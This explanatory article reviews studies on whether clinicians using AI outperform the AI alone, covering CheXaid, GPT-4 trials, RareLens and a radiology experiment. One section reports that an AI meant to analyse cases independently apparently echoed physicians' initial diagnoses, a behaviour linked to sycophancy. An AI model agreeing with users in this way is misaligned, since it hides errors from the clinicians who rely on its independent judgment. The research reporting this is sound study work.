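# When Clinicians Using AI Do Worse Than the AI Alone

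## The CheXaid tuberculosis study and how teams are compared with AI alone

Doctors who see an AI system's advice sometimes diagnose less accurately than the system alone, even when the advice improves their accuracy. In an early example from South Africa, Rajpurkar, O'Connell and colleagues (*CheXaid*, 2020) gave 13 physicians the output of an algorithm that diagnoses tuberculosis (TB) in people with HIV. The physicians got 60% of cases right unaided and 65% with the algorithm's help, while the algorithm alone got 79%.

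Most diagnostic AI advises a clinician. The software reads an X-ray or a patient record and produces a diagnosis or a probability, and the clinician decides how to use it. One argument for this arrangement is that the clinician and the software should catch each other's mistakes. In the CheXaid study, however, physicians using the AI were less accurate than the AI alone, at least on the score the researchers used. How much that matters depends on what the physicians are compared with and which mistakes are counted.

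### Augmentation and complementarity

An experiment can only reveal this pattern if it measures three performances: the clinician without AI, the AI alone, and the team, in which a clinician sees the AI's output and gives the final answer. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish two standards for the team. Augmentation means that the team does better than the human without AI. Synergy, which others call complementarity, is a higher standard because the team must do better than both the human and the AI alone. The CheXaid physicians achieved augmentation but not synergy, since they scored 5 percentage points higher with AI than without it but 14 points lower than the AI alone.

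Augmentation is a weak test when the AI is more accurate than the person, because, as *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes, the person could improve simply by always following its advice. A CheXaid physician who had copied the algorithm on every case would have scored about 79%, so a rise from 60% to 65% is evidence that the advice had some effect, but little indication of how well the physicians used it. Vaccaro and colleagues still see a use for this lower standard where law, ethics or safety rules out using the AI alone.

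The CheXaid result is fairly typical. Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, in medicine and many other fields. They measured each gap in standard deviations of the scores (Hedges' *g*). On average, teams beat humans alone by 0.64 and fell short of the better of human and AI by 0.23. But teams beat the human alone by 0.46 when the human was stronger than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was stronger, as it was in the CheXaid study.

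The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) report that teams beat humans alone by 0.53 across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. Only 171 of those comparisons, fewer than one in ten, included a score for the AI alone and so could have shown a shortfall. In that subset, teams scored 0.35 below the better of the human alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that the 171 may be unusual, so it is risky to assume that teams also fell short in the other 1,784.

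Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, derive a condition for a team to reach complementarity. Suppose the AI is more accurate than the clinician and the team always keeps an answer on which they agree, so that only disagreements matter. The team then beats the AI if and only if the clinician is right more often than wrong when overruling it. A clinician who is less accurate overall can still meet that condition by choosing well when to overrule the AI.

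Campagner and colleagues also compared the accuracy of clinicians alone, the AI alone and the two as a team in seven sets of clinical data, most of them collected with simulated AI advice. The team was more accurate than both the clinicians and the AI in three sets. Clinicians alone were at least as accurate as the AI in those three and less accurate in the other four, which fits the split in the larger meta-analysis. In a study of spinal X-rays, clinicians alone scored 0.79, the AI 0.78 and the team 0.88. In a study of heart tracings, the scores were 0.59, 0.70 and 0.66.

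Even three accuracy figures don't show how much a team could improve. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, give the example of two models that are both 90% accurate. The first makes its mistakes on the cases that clinicians get wrong, so it can't correct their errors, while the second gets those cases right. They want hospitals that are considering a system to first sort cases into four groups: both right, only the clinician wrong, only the AI wrong, and both wrong.

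The highest accuracy a physician and an algorithm can reach together depends on how often they err on the same cases, as a rough calculation with the CheXaid figures shows. Unaided physicians erred on 40% of cases and the algorithm on 21%. If physicians also erred on every case the algorithm got wrong, a team that always chose the correct answer when the two disagreed would be right on 79% of cases. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 8% of cases, and the same team would be right on about 92%. Rajpurkar and colleagues don't report how many errors were shared, so the highest accuracy possible for this team is unknown.

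### How the CheXaid study worked

TB is hard to diagnose in people with advanced HIV. Many cannot produce the sputum that laboratory tests need, their chest X-rays are often atypical or normal, and radiologists are scarce where the two infections most often occur together. Rajpurkar and colleagues wanted a tool for the generalist physicians who read these X-rays in practice.

The CheXaid study combined records of 677 HIV-positive patients with suspected TB from two earlier studies at hospitals in Cape Town. The first enrolled inpatients with a cough and at least one World Health Organization danger sign, and the second enrolled people with at least one TB symptom in a hospital emergency centre. Of the 677 patients, 563 were randomly assigned to the training set and 114 to the test set. The algorithm used the chest X-ray and eight clinical variables: age, temperature, oxygen saturation, haemoglobin,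 white cell count, CD4 count (a measure of immune function), current HIV treatment and any previous TB. Before this training, it had learned general X-ray features from more than 224,000 other chest X-rays.

The study used laboratory tests to determine which patients had TB. A patient in the test set counted as having TB only if a culture or a rapid molecular test of sputum or fluid from around the lungs was positive, and every patient had given at least two sputum samples for culture. This is a better standard than the judgment of an expert panel reading the same X-rays, because the panel might make the same mistakes as the physicians. The tests could still have missed some infections.

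The 13 physicians had between six months and 25 years of experience diagnosing TB in people with HIV. Each assessed all 114 test cases on a website, a randomly chosen half with the algorithm's help and the rest without, with a separate random split for each physician. They saw the X-ray and the clinical variables for every case. For assisted cases, they also saw the algorithm's estimate as one of five categories, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a picture highlighting the parts of the X-ray most consistent with TB, according to the algorithm. Beforehand, they could practise on up to 104 other cases and see the true diagnosis after each answer.

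Rajpurkar and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity as well as accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a reader correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. In the table below, brackets show 95% confidence intervals. The last two columns, which are not in the paper, apply its rates to 100 patients at the test set's TB prevalence of 41.2% (41.2 people with TB and 58.8 without).

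| | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed cases per 100 patients | False alarms per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians unaided | 0.60 (0.57–0.63) | 0.70 (0.64–0.77) | 0.52 (0.45–0.59) | 12 | 28 |
| Physicians with CheXaid | 0.65 (0.60–0.70) | 0.73 (0.66–0.80) | 0.61 (0.52–0.70) | 11 | 23 |
| CheXaid alone | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | 0.67 (0.62–0.73) | 0.87 (0.85–0.90) | 14 | 8 |

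The gain from assistance was statistically significant (*p* = 0.002), though Rajpurkar and colleagues call it modest and say its clinical significance is unclear. The gap between assisted physicians and the algorithm was much larger (*p* < 0.001).

The narrow interval around the algorithm's 0.79 reflects how the score varied across the 13 sets of assisted cases, which all came from the same 114 patients. When scored once on the full test set, the algorithm had an accuracy of 0.78, with an interval from 0.70 to 0.85. This wider interval better indicates how accurate it would be on new patients of the same kind. The direction of the result seems reliable, but the 14-point difference is less precise than it looks.

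### Missed cases and false alarms

The algorithm was more accurate than the physicians only because it was better at clearing people who did not have TB. On the point estimates, it missed slightly more infections than the physicians did, with or without AI assistance. Accuracy doesn't show this because it counts missed infections and false alarms equally. It is also a weak measure in this test set because a rule that called nobody infected would have been right 59% of the time, about as often as the unaided physicians, without finding any TB.

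Per 100 patients, handing the decision to the algorithm would avoid about 15 false alarms and add two to three missed cases. That is about six false alarms avoided for each added missed case, so the algorithm's mix of errors is preferable only if a missed case is less than about six times as bad as a false alarm. This is also arithmetic on the published rates, not a finding of the study.

Research on treatment decisions offers a way to judge whether six is a high bar. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to estimate the probability of disease at which treating and not treating are equally good. If a missed case is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, that threshold is 1/(1 + *k*), so a ratio of six corresponds to a threshold of about 14%.

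The estimates fall well to either side. One study in the review, led by Tom Boyles, who is also a CheXaid author, inferred thresholds from clinicians' decisions about hypothetical patients with HIV. The threshold was 3.4% for an unstable inpatient with possible TB, which implies that a missed case is about 28 times as bad as a false alarm. For a stable inpatient it was 79.6%, which implies that a false alarm is worse. Keter, Van Heerden and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of therapeutic threshold for tuberculosis using adapted nominal group technique*, asked health workers in South Africa and Lesotho about stable outpatients and got 27.7% or 37.7%, depending on the method. Those thresholds imply that a missed case is roughly two or three times as bad as a false alarm.

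By these values, the algorithm's errors are preferable for stable patients and the assisted physicians' errors are preferable for unstable ones. The CheXaid patients were in hospital, and those from the first dataset had at least one danger sign, so the values for unstable patients could plausibly apply to them. De Rooij and colleagues also report that thresholds calculated from the expected harms of TB and its treatment tend to be only 2–3%, far below what most physicians say they would act on. If those calculations are right, missed cases should count very heavily.

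The overlap between the sensitivity intervals (0.66–0.80 for the team, 0.62–0.73 for the algorithm) weakens this defence of the physicians, because the algorithm's extra missed cases may be noise. If the true sensitivities were equal, the algorithm would do better under any weighting of the errors. The break-even ratio would fall to about three if the true gap were twice the observed one.

The algorithm's balance of errors also depended on an adjustable cut-off. The algorithm produced a probability of TB, and Rajpurkar and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a diagnosis. A lower cut-off would catch more cases but raise more false alarms. They do not report results at other cut-offs, but they report an area under the curve of 0.83, which is the chance that the algorithm gives a randomly chosen patient with TB a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it. If the curve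 has the standard textbook shape, a cut-off that matched the assisted physicians' 73% sensitivity would give a specificity of about 77%, compared with their 61%. This is an estimate from a summary figure, and the real curve could differ, but it suggests that the algorithm could have missed no more cases than the team while raising fewer false alarms.

Other TB software errs in the opposite direction. Kazemzadeh, Kiraly and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Multi-Site Validation of AI to Detect Tuberculosis and Chest X-Ray Abnormalities*, tested a system on 1,978 adults in a population with high rates of TB and HIV. It was more sensitive than radiologists but less specific, according to a 2 Minute Medicine summary, *Artificial intelligence demonstrates non inferiority to radiologists at tuberculosis detection*. CheXaid's tendency to miss cases is therefore specific to its algorithm and the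 cut-off used, and not a general feature of TB software.

### How far the algorithm's lead would carry

The 114 test patients came from the same two datasets as the training patients, which makes the test easier for any algorithm. In a harder test, Rajpurkar and colleagues trained the algorithm on one dataset and tested it on the other. Its accuracy fell to 0.67 (0.62–0.72) when it was trained on the first dataset and to 0.60 (0.55–0.66) when it was trained on the second. The assisted physicians' accuracy of 0.65 lies between those figures, so the algorithm's lead might disappear in an unfamiliar group of patients.

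The comparison is rough because the physicians never read those larger sets of cases. Each of these versions was also trained on data from fewer patients than the main one, which could explain some of the drop. But the two datasets come from the same city and share a hospital, so performance could drop further in another country.

The physicians had less information than they would have had on a ward. They could not examine the patient, take a detailed history or see other laboratory results, and the images were below diagnostic quality. The task was also narrower than real practice. The algorithm checked only for TB, whereas a physician also has to consider bacterial and fungal pneumonia, and one of the source studies had excluded patients with worsening heart failure or chronic lung disease. These conditions probably make the algorithm look better against physicians than it would at the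 bedside, although nobody has measured by how much. Rajpurkar and colleagues conclude that real use would need a clinician's input, but they also suggest that the algorithm might be used alone where experts are hard to reach.

### Why the physicians did not do better

Rajpurkar and colleagues offer three possible explanations but tested none of them. The physicians may have mistrusted the algorithm, they may have been overconfident in their own diagnoses, or the display may have given them too little information, because it used five categories instead of a percentage.

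The third deserves more attention than it gets in the paper. The middle category, "possible", covered probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Estimates of 0.45 and 0.55 therefore looked identical to the physician, but when the algorithm was scored alone, 0.45 counted as "no TB" and 0.55 as "TB". The algorithm received credit for a distinction that the physicians never saw. The paper does not report how many such cases there were, so they could account for a trivial part of the gap or a fair part of it.

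The highlighted X-ray may also have been a poor guide. When Rajpurkar and colleagues trained a version of the algorithm without the clinical variables, its accuracy dropped to 0.61, about the level of the unaided physicians. Much of the algorithm's accuracy evidently came from its use of the blood results and other measurements. The highlighting could direct a physician to a patch of lung, but it could not show that a low haemoglobin had changed the estimate.

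Lack of practice is a less likely explanation. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis, found that teams tended to outperform both humans alone and AI alone in studies that paired explanations with feedback on the right answer. The CheXaid physicians had both during their practice session and still did much worse than the AI alone. This single result doesn't overturn the average, and the reanalysis calls for experiments that vary feedback directly.

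Each physician in the CheXaid study read a given case either with the advice or without it, never both, so the data cannot show which answers the advice changed, or whether physicians rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Rajpurkar later worked on a radiology experiment that could look at this more directly. In that experiment, described in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight.

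## Doctors using GPT-4: the 2024 trial and a redesigned version

The CheXaid physicians saw one fixed estimate per patient, whereas physicians using a chatbot decide what to ask, how much of the case to paste in and whether to follow up. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported an early randomised trial of GPT-4, the large language model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in late 2023. Later studies often start from this trial. Models have improved a great deal since, so it is now more useful as evidence about how physicians use a chatbot than about how good chatbots are.

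### The 2024 diagnosis trial

Goh and colleagues recruited 50 physicians, about half of them still in specialist training, through email lists at three US academic medical centres. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the reference site UpToDate, while the rest had only the usual resources. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, or written patient cases, with a history, examination findings and test results.

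The vignettes describe real patients and come from a set of 105 that a 1994 study used to evaluate diagnostic software. They have never been published, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. Goh and colleagues replaced phrases that would give away a diagnosis, changing "livedo reticularis" to "purple, red, lacy rash", for example.

For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Graders scored every part of each answer without knowing which group it came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, and the adjusted difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). That range is consistent with either a small harm or a useful benefit from GPT-4. The odds of a correct final diagnosis were 1.4 times as high with GPT-4, but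 this estimate was also imprecise (0.7 to 2.8).

GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Goh and colleagues report that it scored 16 points higher (2 to 30, *p* = 0.03) than the physicians *without* GPT-4. That estimate differs from 92 minus 74 because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between physicians and between cases. The medians for GPT-4 alone and the physicians using it also differ by 16 points (92 minus 76), but the reported interval and *p*-value do not apply to that comparison.

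The paper gives no such estimate for GPT-4 alone against the physicians who used it, but its discussion says that GPT-4 alone did significantly better than both groups. *From tool to teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) repeats the claim when introducing its own trial.

The missing figure, GPT-4's lead over the team, is roughly 14 points, because GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above the unaided physicians and the team scored 2 points above them. The two groups of physicians were the same size, so the interval should be about as wide as the published one, or roughly 0 to 28 points. The team probably did worse than GPT-4 alone, but the difference could be trivial or very large.

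The interval is so wide partly because the AI-alone arm had only 18 answers, from three runs of GPT-4 on each of the six cases. The researchers had also refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas the physicians had no training in prompting. The AI-alone arm therefore had a better prompt as well as no physician, and the trial can't separate the effects of these two differences. Every physician whose transcript survived used GPT-4, but the trial didn't require them to give it the whole case.

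Goh and colleagues warn against reading the result as support for diagnosis without a physician. Clinicians had already gathered and summarised the information in each vignette, which is a large part of diagnostic work.

### The treatment trial

Many of the same researchers ran a second trial at almost the same time, this one about deciding what to do for a patient. For example, a 2 cm lung nodule found by chance might call for an immediate biopsy in a patient who is unlikely to come back, but only repeat scans in a patient with a short life expectancy. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, Goh, Gallo, Strong and colleagues (2025) gave 92 physicians an hour for up to five cases of this kind. The physicians received each case in stages and could not go back to change earlier answers.

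GPT-4 helped doctors in this study, raising their mean score from 35.7% without it to 43.0% with it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, and the adjusted difference between doctors using GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone was −0.9 points (−9.0 to 7.2). The expert panels who wrote the scoring guides gave points for every reasonable answer they could think of, so the low percentages don't mean poor care.

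Physicians using GPT-4 scored close to GPT-4 alone, though the confidence interval includes a shortfall larger than the benefit of assistance. The AI-alone arm was again small, with 25 answers, which made comparisons with it imprecise. GPT-4 alone beat the unaided physicians by 7.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (−0.7 to 15.4), even though the assisted physicians' smaller advantage of 6.5 points was.

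By these estimates, physicians gained most of GPT-4's advantage in the treatment trial (6.5 of 7.3 points) but little of it in the diagnosis trial (2 of 16 points). The reason for this difference is unknown. Training is an unlikely explanation, because physicians in both trials came from the same three centres and had little or no training with the tool. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a narrative review, suggests that the task, the available information, the scoring or the way physicians interacted with GPT-4 could explain it.

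The treatment trial's scoring is especially questionable because graders took no points off for wrong answers, and longer answers tended to score higher. Adjusting for length cut the benefit of GPT-4 from 6.5 to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). A single reviewer also found little difference in potential harm between the groups, rating 7.7% of answers with GPT-4 and 7.5% without it as potentially causing severe harm. So GPT-4 seems to have made the physicians' answers more complete, but there is less evidence that it made them safer.

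### Building a system for collaboration

Everett and colleagues, who included several of the 2024 researchers, suspected that an ordinary chatbot was the wrong tool. They used a detailed prompt to make GPT-4 follow a set procedure, without retraining it. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they tested this version with 70 physicians, using the same six vignettes, answer format and scoring as the 2024 diagnosis trial.

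In the AI-second group, physicians first answered each case using their usual resources. They then pasted the vignette and their answers into the system, which was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. The system gave five ranked diagnoses and seven next steps. It then combined its analysis with the physician's, marking whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, and critiquing each one. Physicians could discuss the case with the system before deciding whether to revise their answers.

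In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the vignette into the AI at the start and read its analysis before answering. Reading the synthesis was optional.

There was no separate group without AI. The four scores came from the following sets of answers:

| Condition | Whose answers | Answers scored | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | First answers of the AI-second group | 146 | 75% |
| AI second | Final answers of the same physicians | 146 | 82% |
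| AI first | Final answers of the AI-first group | 108 | 85% |
| AI alone | A sample of the system's first outputs in the AI-first group | 30 | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with the system than without AI, by 9.9 points when the AI went first (4.7 to 15) and by 6.8 points when it went second (4.0 to 9.6). The difference between the two orders was not significant. The AI seems to have helped most with the weakest answers, since very low scores became much rarer in both groups.

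Everett and colleagues report no statistically significant difference between the teams and AI alone. Their abstract gives the AI-alone score as 90%, which appears to be a rounded median (89.5%), but gives means for the other groups. When all the scores are means, the AI-first team was 2 points behind AI alone and the AI-second team was 5 points behind.

"Not statistically different" means only that the data can't rule out a difference of zero. To show that the team and the AI are equally good, researchers would need to decide in advance the largest gap that wouldn't matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit. Everett and colleagues set no such limit and give no interval for this comparison. They planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference between the two orders, so it could easily miss a smaller gap between a team and 30 AI outputs.

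Goh and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of about 16 points when planning their trial. With that spread, a rough calculation comparing 108 team answers with 30 AI outputs gives a margin of error of nearly 7 points in each direction. The AI-first team could be anywhere from about 9 points worse than AI alone to 5 points better. This calculation ignores that each physician answered several cases, and the real interval could be wider or narrower.

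### What else could explain the improvement

Everett and colleagues credit their design for the gains. They argue mainly that a better model can't be the reason, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in both trials (a median of 92% in the first and 89.5% in the second). That seems right, but the physicians also differed in how often they used AI. In the 2024 trial, 16% used the chatbot at least weekly, while 39% in the redesigned trial used generative AI that often.

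Everett and colleagues acknowledge that this difference could limit how well their results apply to other physicians. It could also explain part of the gain. In the 2024 trial, physicians who used the chatbot more than monthly scored 5 points higher with GPT-4 than without it (−7 to 16), while less frequent users scored half a point lower (−8 to 7). Those intervals overlap almost completely, so this is a hint at most. The later trial had no third group using the ordinary chatbot in 2025, which would have shown whether the difference contributed to the gain.

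Some of the benefit may also have come from simpler parts of the procedure. A facilitator demonstrated the system live, and every physician had instructions to paste in the full vignette. Physicians in the AI-second group also saw their own answers again, which might have raised scores without any AI. The AI-first result avoids this problem because it comes from comparing different physicians.

Only 4 of the headline score's 19 points are for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient. On those 4 points, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher than the AI-second group (1.1 to 16), a difference that the headline score obscures. When the AI went second, the score for these decisions still rose more often than it fell (36% of cases versus 8%).

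### When the AI follows the physician

One argument for letting the physician answer first is that the physician and the AI then give independent opinions. But in the session transcripts, the facilitator saw signs that what the physician had written was influencing the AI's supposedly independent analysis. After the trial, Everett and colleagues checked for this influence in 58 cases, 29 from each group, drawn from two of the vignettes.

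The researchers counted how often the AI's list included all three of a physician's initial diagnoses. This happened in 48% of cases when the AI had seen those diagnoses. They also matched physicians' answers with AI outputs on the same vignette from the AI-first group, where the AI had seen no physician's answers, and complete overlap was 3%. For next steps, complete overlap was 52% when the AI had seen the physician's answers and 24% when it had not.

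Each group had 29 cases, so 48% is 14 cases and 3% is one case. The exact rates are uncertain and the check covered only two vignettes, but the difference in diagnoses is too large to attribute to chance. Everett and colleagues link it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which may arise because people rate agreeable answers more highly during training.

If the AI adopts a physician's wrong diagnosis, the synthesis will show agreement when it should warn the physician. The overlap doesn't prove that this happened often. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still have room for a better one, and Everett and colleagues don't report whether its accuracy fell. But the instruction to ignore the physician's answers clearly wasn't enough. A safer design would have the AI analyse the vignette in a separate conversation,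 before it receives any of the physician's answers.

### Newer evidence on language models

Pooled results suggest that the small benefit in the 2024 diagnosis trial was not unusual. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies of physicians diagnosing with and without a language model, and found an average improvement of 0.20 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.29). According to Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026), an update of this preprint extends the search to June 2026 and covers 42 studies, with almost the same estimate of 0.22 (0.18 to 0.27).

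On the scale of the 2024 trial, 0.22 standard deviations is about 3.5 points. Goh and colleagues planned for enough physicians to detect a difference of 8 points, so their trial would probably have missed a benefit that small. Their result of 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, is compatible with a 3.5-point benefit.

Results also vary a lot around the average. RheumNow's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model certified in the EU, in which physicians became faster at diagnosing rheumatic conditions but no more accurate. Most studies in the updated meta-analysis were preprints or took place in simulated settings. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews this literature, also warns of substantial publication bias, which could mean the true average is lower.

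Tretow and colleagues compared physicians with and without AI, so their average can't show whether teams do worse than AI alone. A smaller meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, looked at studies that compared clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together. It found that teams "did not universally outperform AI-only". Only ten studies were eligible, and only two covered diagnostic accuracy, so the estimate for diagnostic accuracy was too imprecise to be useful.

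One of the clearest recent shortfalls appeared in a study of rare diseases. *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that collects answers from several language models and learns how much weight to give each. The system flags possible rare diseases at the first visit, diagnoses them, recommends treatment and predicts the outcome. Chen and colleagues tested it with 23 physicians on 371 patients with rare diseases and 916 without. The physicians assessed each case before seeing the system's output.

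RareLens alone got every stage right for 21.3% of the patients with rare diseases, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for unaided physicians. This standard is harsh, since one mistake at any stage counts as failure. RareLens was already ahead at the first visit, when it flagged 78% of the rare cases, compared with 57% for physicians using it and 37% for unaided physicians. By the end of the first diagnosis, RareLens was still right on 52% and physicians using it on 32%. If the cases those physicians failed to flag were no harder to diagnose than the rest, they account for about three-fifths of that 20-point gap.

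These scores leave out the patients who did not have a rare disease. Across all 1,287 patients, accuracy at the first visit was between 76.4% and 82.9% in every condition of the study. Given the shares of rare cases flagged, RareLens can have correctly cleared at most 85% of the patients without a rare disease, while unaided physicians must have cleared at least 92%. Chen and colleagues say that the physicians' figure was essentially unchanged when they had assistance. Physicians using RareLens therefore missed more rare diseases than RareLens alone but raised fewer false alarms. The CheXaid algorithm and the physicians in its study also differed in the kinds of mistakes they made. A missed rare disease may leave a patient undiagnosed for years, and a false alarm may lead to unnecessary specialist tests.

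Seeing the system's output led physicians to correct 49.8% of their wrong answers at the first visit and to abandon 7.3% of their right ones. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports similar correction rates for another system, from 35.4% to 47.2% depending on the physician. In both studies, physicians left at least half of their errors uncorrected after seeing the advice. The AI will also have been wrong in some of those cases. Chen and colleagues suggest that in the other cases physicians may have distrusted the advice or held on to their first impressions, but the researchers did not measure either.

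## Why clinicians lose the AI's advantage: advice ignored and errors accepted

A clinician using AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if they correct more of its wrong answers than they make right answers wrong. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, and the clinician corrects a share *r* of its errors and changes a share *s* of its right answers to wrong ones. The condition is then that (1 − *a*) × *r* is greater than *a* × *s*.

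Suppose, for illustration, that a clinician reviews an AI's answers to 1,000 cases, correcting 30% of its errors (*r*) and changing 5% of its right answers to wrong ones (*s*). If the AI is 60% accurate, it gets 600 cases right. The clinician corrects 120 of its 400 errors and makes 30 of its right answers wrong, so the team gets 690 right. If the AI is 90% accurate, the clinician corrects only 30 of its 100 errors and makes 45 right answers wrong, so the team gets 885 right, compared with 900 for the AI alone. At these rates, the team does worse than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy passes about 86%. The team can beat a 90% accurate AI only if *r* is more than nine times *s*.

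The table below applies this to the seven clinical datasets from Campagner and colleagues, using their published counts. A "corrected" error is any case where the AI was wrong and the final answer was right, even if the clinician had been right from the start.

| Dataset | AI accuracy | AI errors corrected (*r*) | Right AI answers spoiled (*s*) | Team's net gain over AI, per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
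| Knee MRI | 80% | 66% | 20% | −30 |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 29% | 17% | −36 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | 83% | 49% | 16% | −56 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 81% | 39% | 10% | −5 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 80% | 63% | 10% | +43 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 73% | 42% | 5% | +73 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 86% | 11% | +104 |

The radiologists reading knee scans corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors, a higher share than the endoscopists judging colorectal lesions did. They still did worse than the AI because they replaced a fifth of its right answers with wrong ones.

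Clinicians in these studies answered before they saw the AI's advice, so the counts also show how often they ignored correct advice or accepted errors. In the four datasets where clinicians using AI did worse than the AI alone, clinicians started with a wrong answer and then saw the right one from the AI 2,016 times. They kept their wrong answer 66% of the time. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer only 14% of the time. Ignoring correct advice therefore reduced accuracy much more than accepting errors did. But all four studies used simulated AI advice. In the colorectal study, which used a real tool, clinicians ignored right answers less often (23%) and accepted wrong ones more often (36%).

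### The radiology experiment

Rajpurkar and colleagues suggested mistrust and overconfidence as explanations for the CheXaid result, and both could lead clinicians to ignore good advice. In an experiment that measured more precisely what clinicians do with AI advice, Agarwal and colleagues asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had used.

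Radiologists vary widely in skill, so the researchers had each one work both with and without the AI. The largest group, 159 radiologists, read 15 patients in each of the four conditions and never saw the same patient twice. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions. The other 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The repeat readings in these last two groups show how the advice changed a radiologist's estimate for a particular patient, which the CheXaid data could not show.

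Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so "accuracy" here means agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to its own on average, but did not make them more accurate on average. Clinical history brought their estimates 4% closer to the panel's answers, though some of that improvement may have arisen because the panel had also seen the history.

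The AI's predictions made little difference on average because their gains and losses roughly cancelled out. They improved radiologists' decisions when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and made them worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also helped radiologists who had been unsure, but those who had been confident that a finding was absent did worse with them. The radiologists must have combined the evidence incorrectly, because someone who combined it correctly would give unhelpful advice no weight and so should never do worse on average with extra information.

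### Underweighting and double counting

To identify the mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how radiologists revise their estimates. It uses odds, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4 to 1:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(odds from the radiologist's own reading)

The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times more likely its output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. A radiologist who reasons correctly takes account of what they already know when judging that strength, and *b* and *d* both equal 1. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist is underweighting the AI.

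Radiologists can also make the mistake of treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Both assessments are based on the same X-ray, so some of what the AI detects is already part of the radiologist's estimate and shouldn't be counted twice.

An invented example shows how the two mistakes differ. Suppose 20% of patients have a finding, and the radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the finding as in those without it. That raises the radiologist's estimate to 50%. What should happen next depends on what the AI has detected:

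- **The AI has detected only a different sign, also four times as common in patients with the finding.** This is new evidence, and the estimate should rise to 80%. A radiologist who underweights it might stop at 59%.
- **The AI has detected only the same shadow, and also reports 50%.** This adds nothing, so the estimate should stay at 50%. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would go up to 80%.
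- **The AI has detected the same shadow plus something that counts against the finding, and reports 30%.** The estimate should fall to 30%. But 30% is higher than the 20% starting point, so a radiologist who treats it as independent evidence would go *up*, to 63%.

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made both mistakes. They estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence far less weight than their own (the 59% above uses the 0.26 estimate). The model in which radiologists ignored the overlap also fitted much better than versions in which they allowed for it.

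Double counting explains why the AI could do harm. A radiologist who only underweights the AI still moves in the right direction, but not far enough. In the experiment, however, radiologists' average estimates rose when the AI gave a probability between 20% and 60%, although correct reasoning would have lowered them. Under the model, double counting would push a radiologist the wrong way in about a fifth of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction moved radiologists' estimates about 4 percentage points further from the panel's answer.

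Open distrust doesn't seem to explain the underweighting. The radiologists had studied 50 example cases with the AI's output, and only 16% of the radiologists surveyed afterwards thought the AI was inaccurate.

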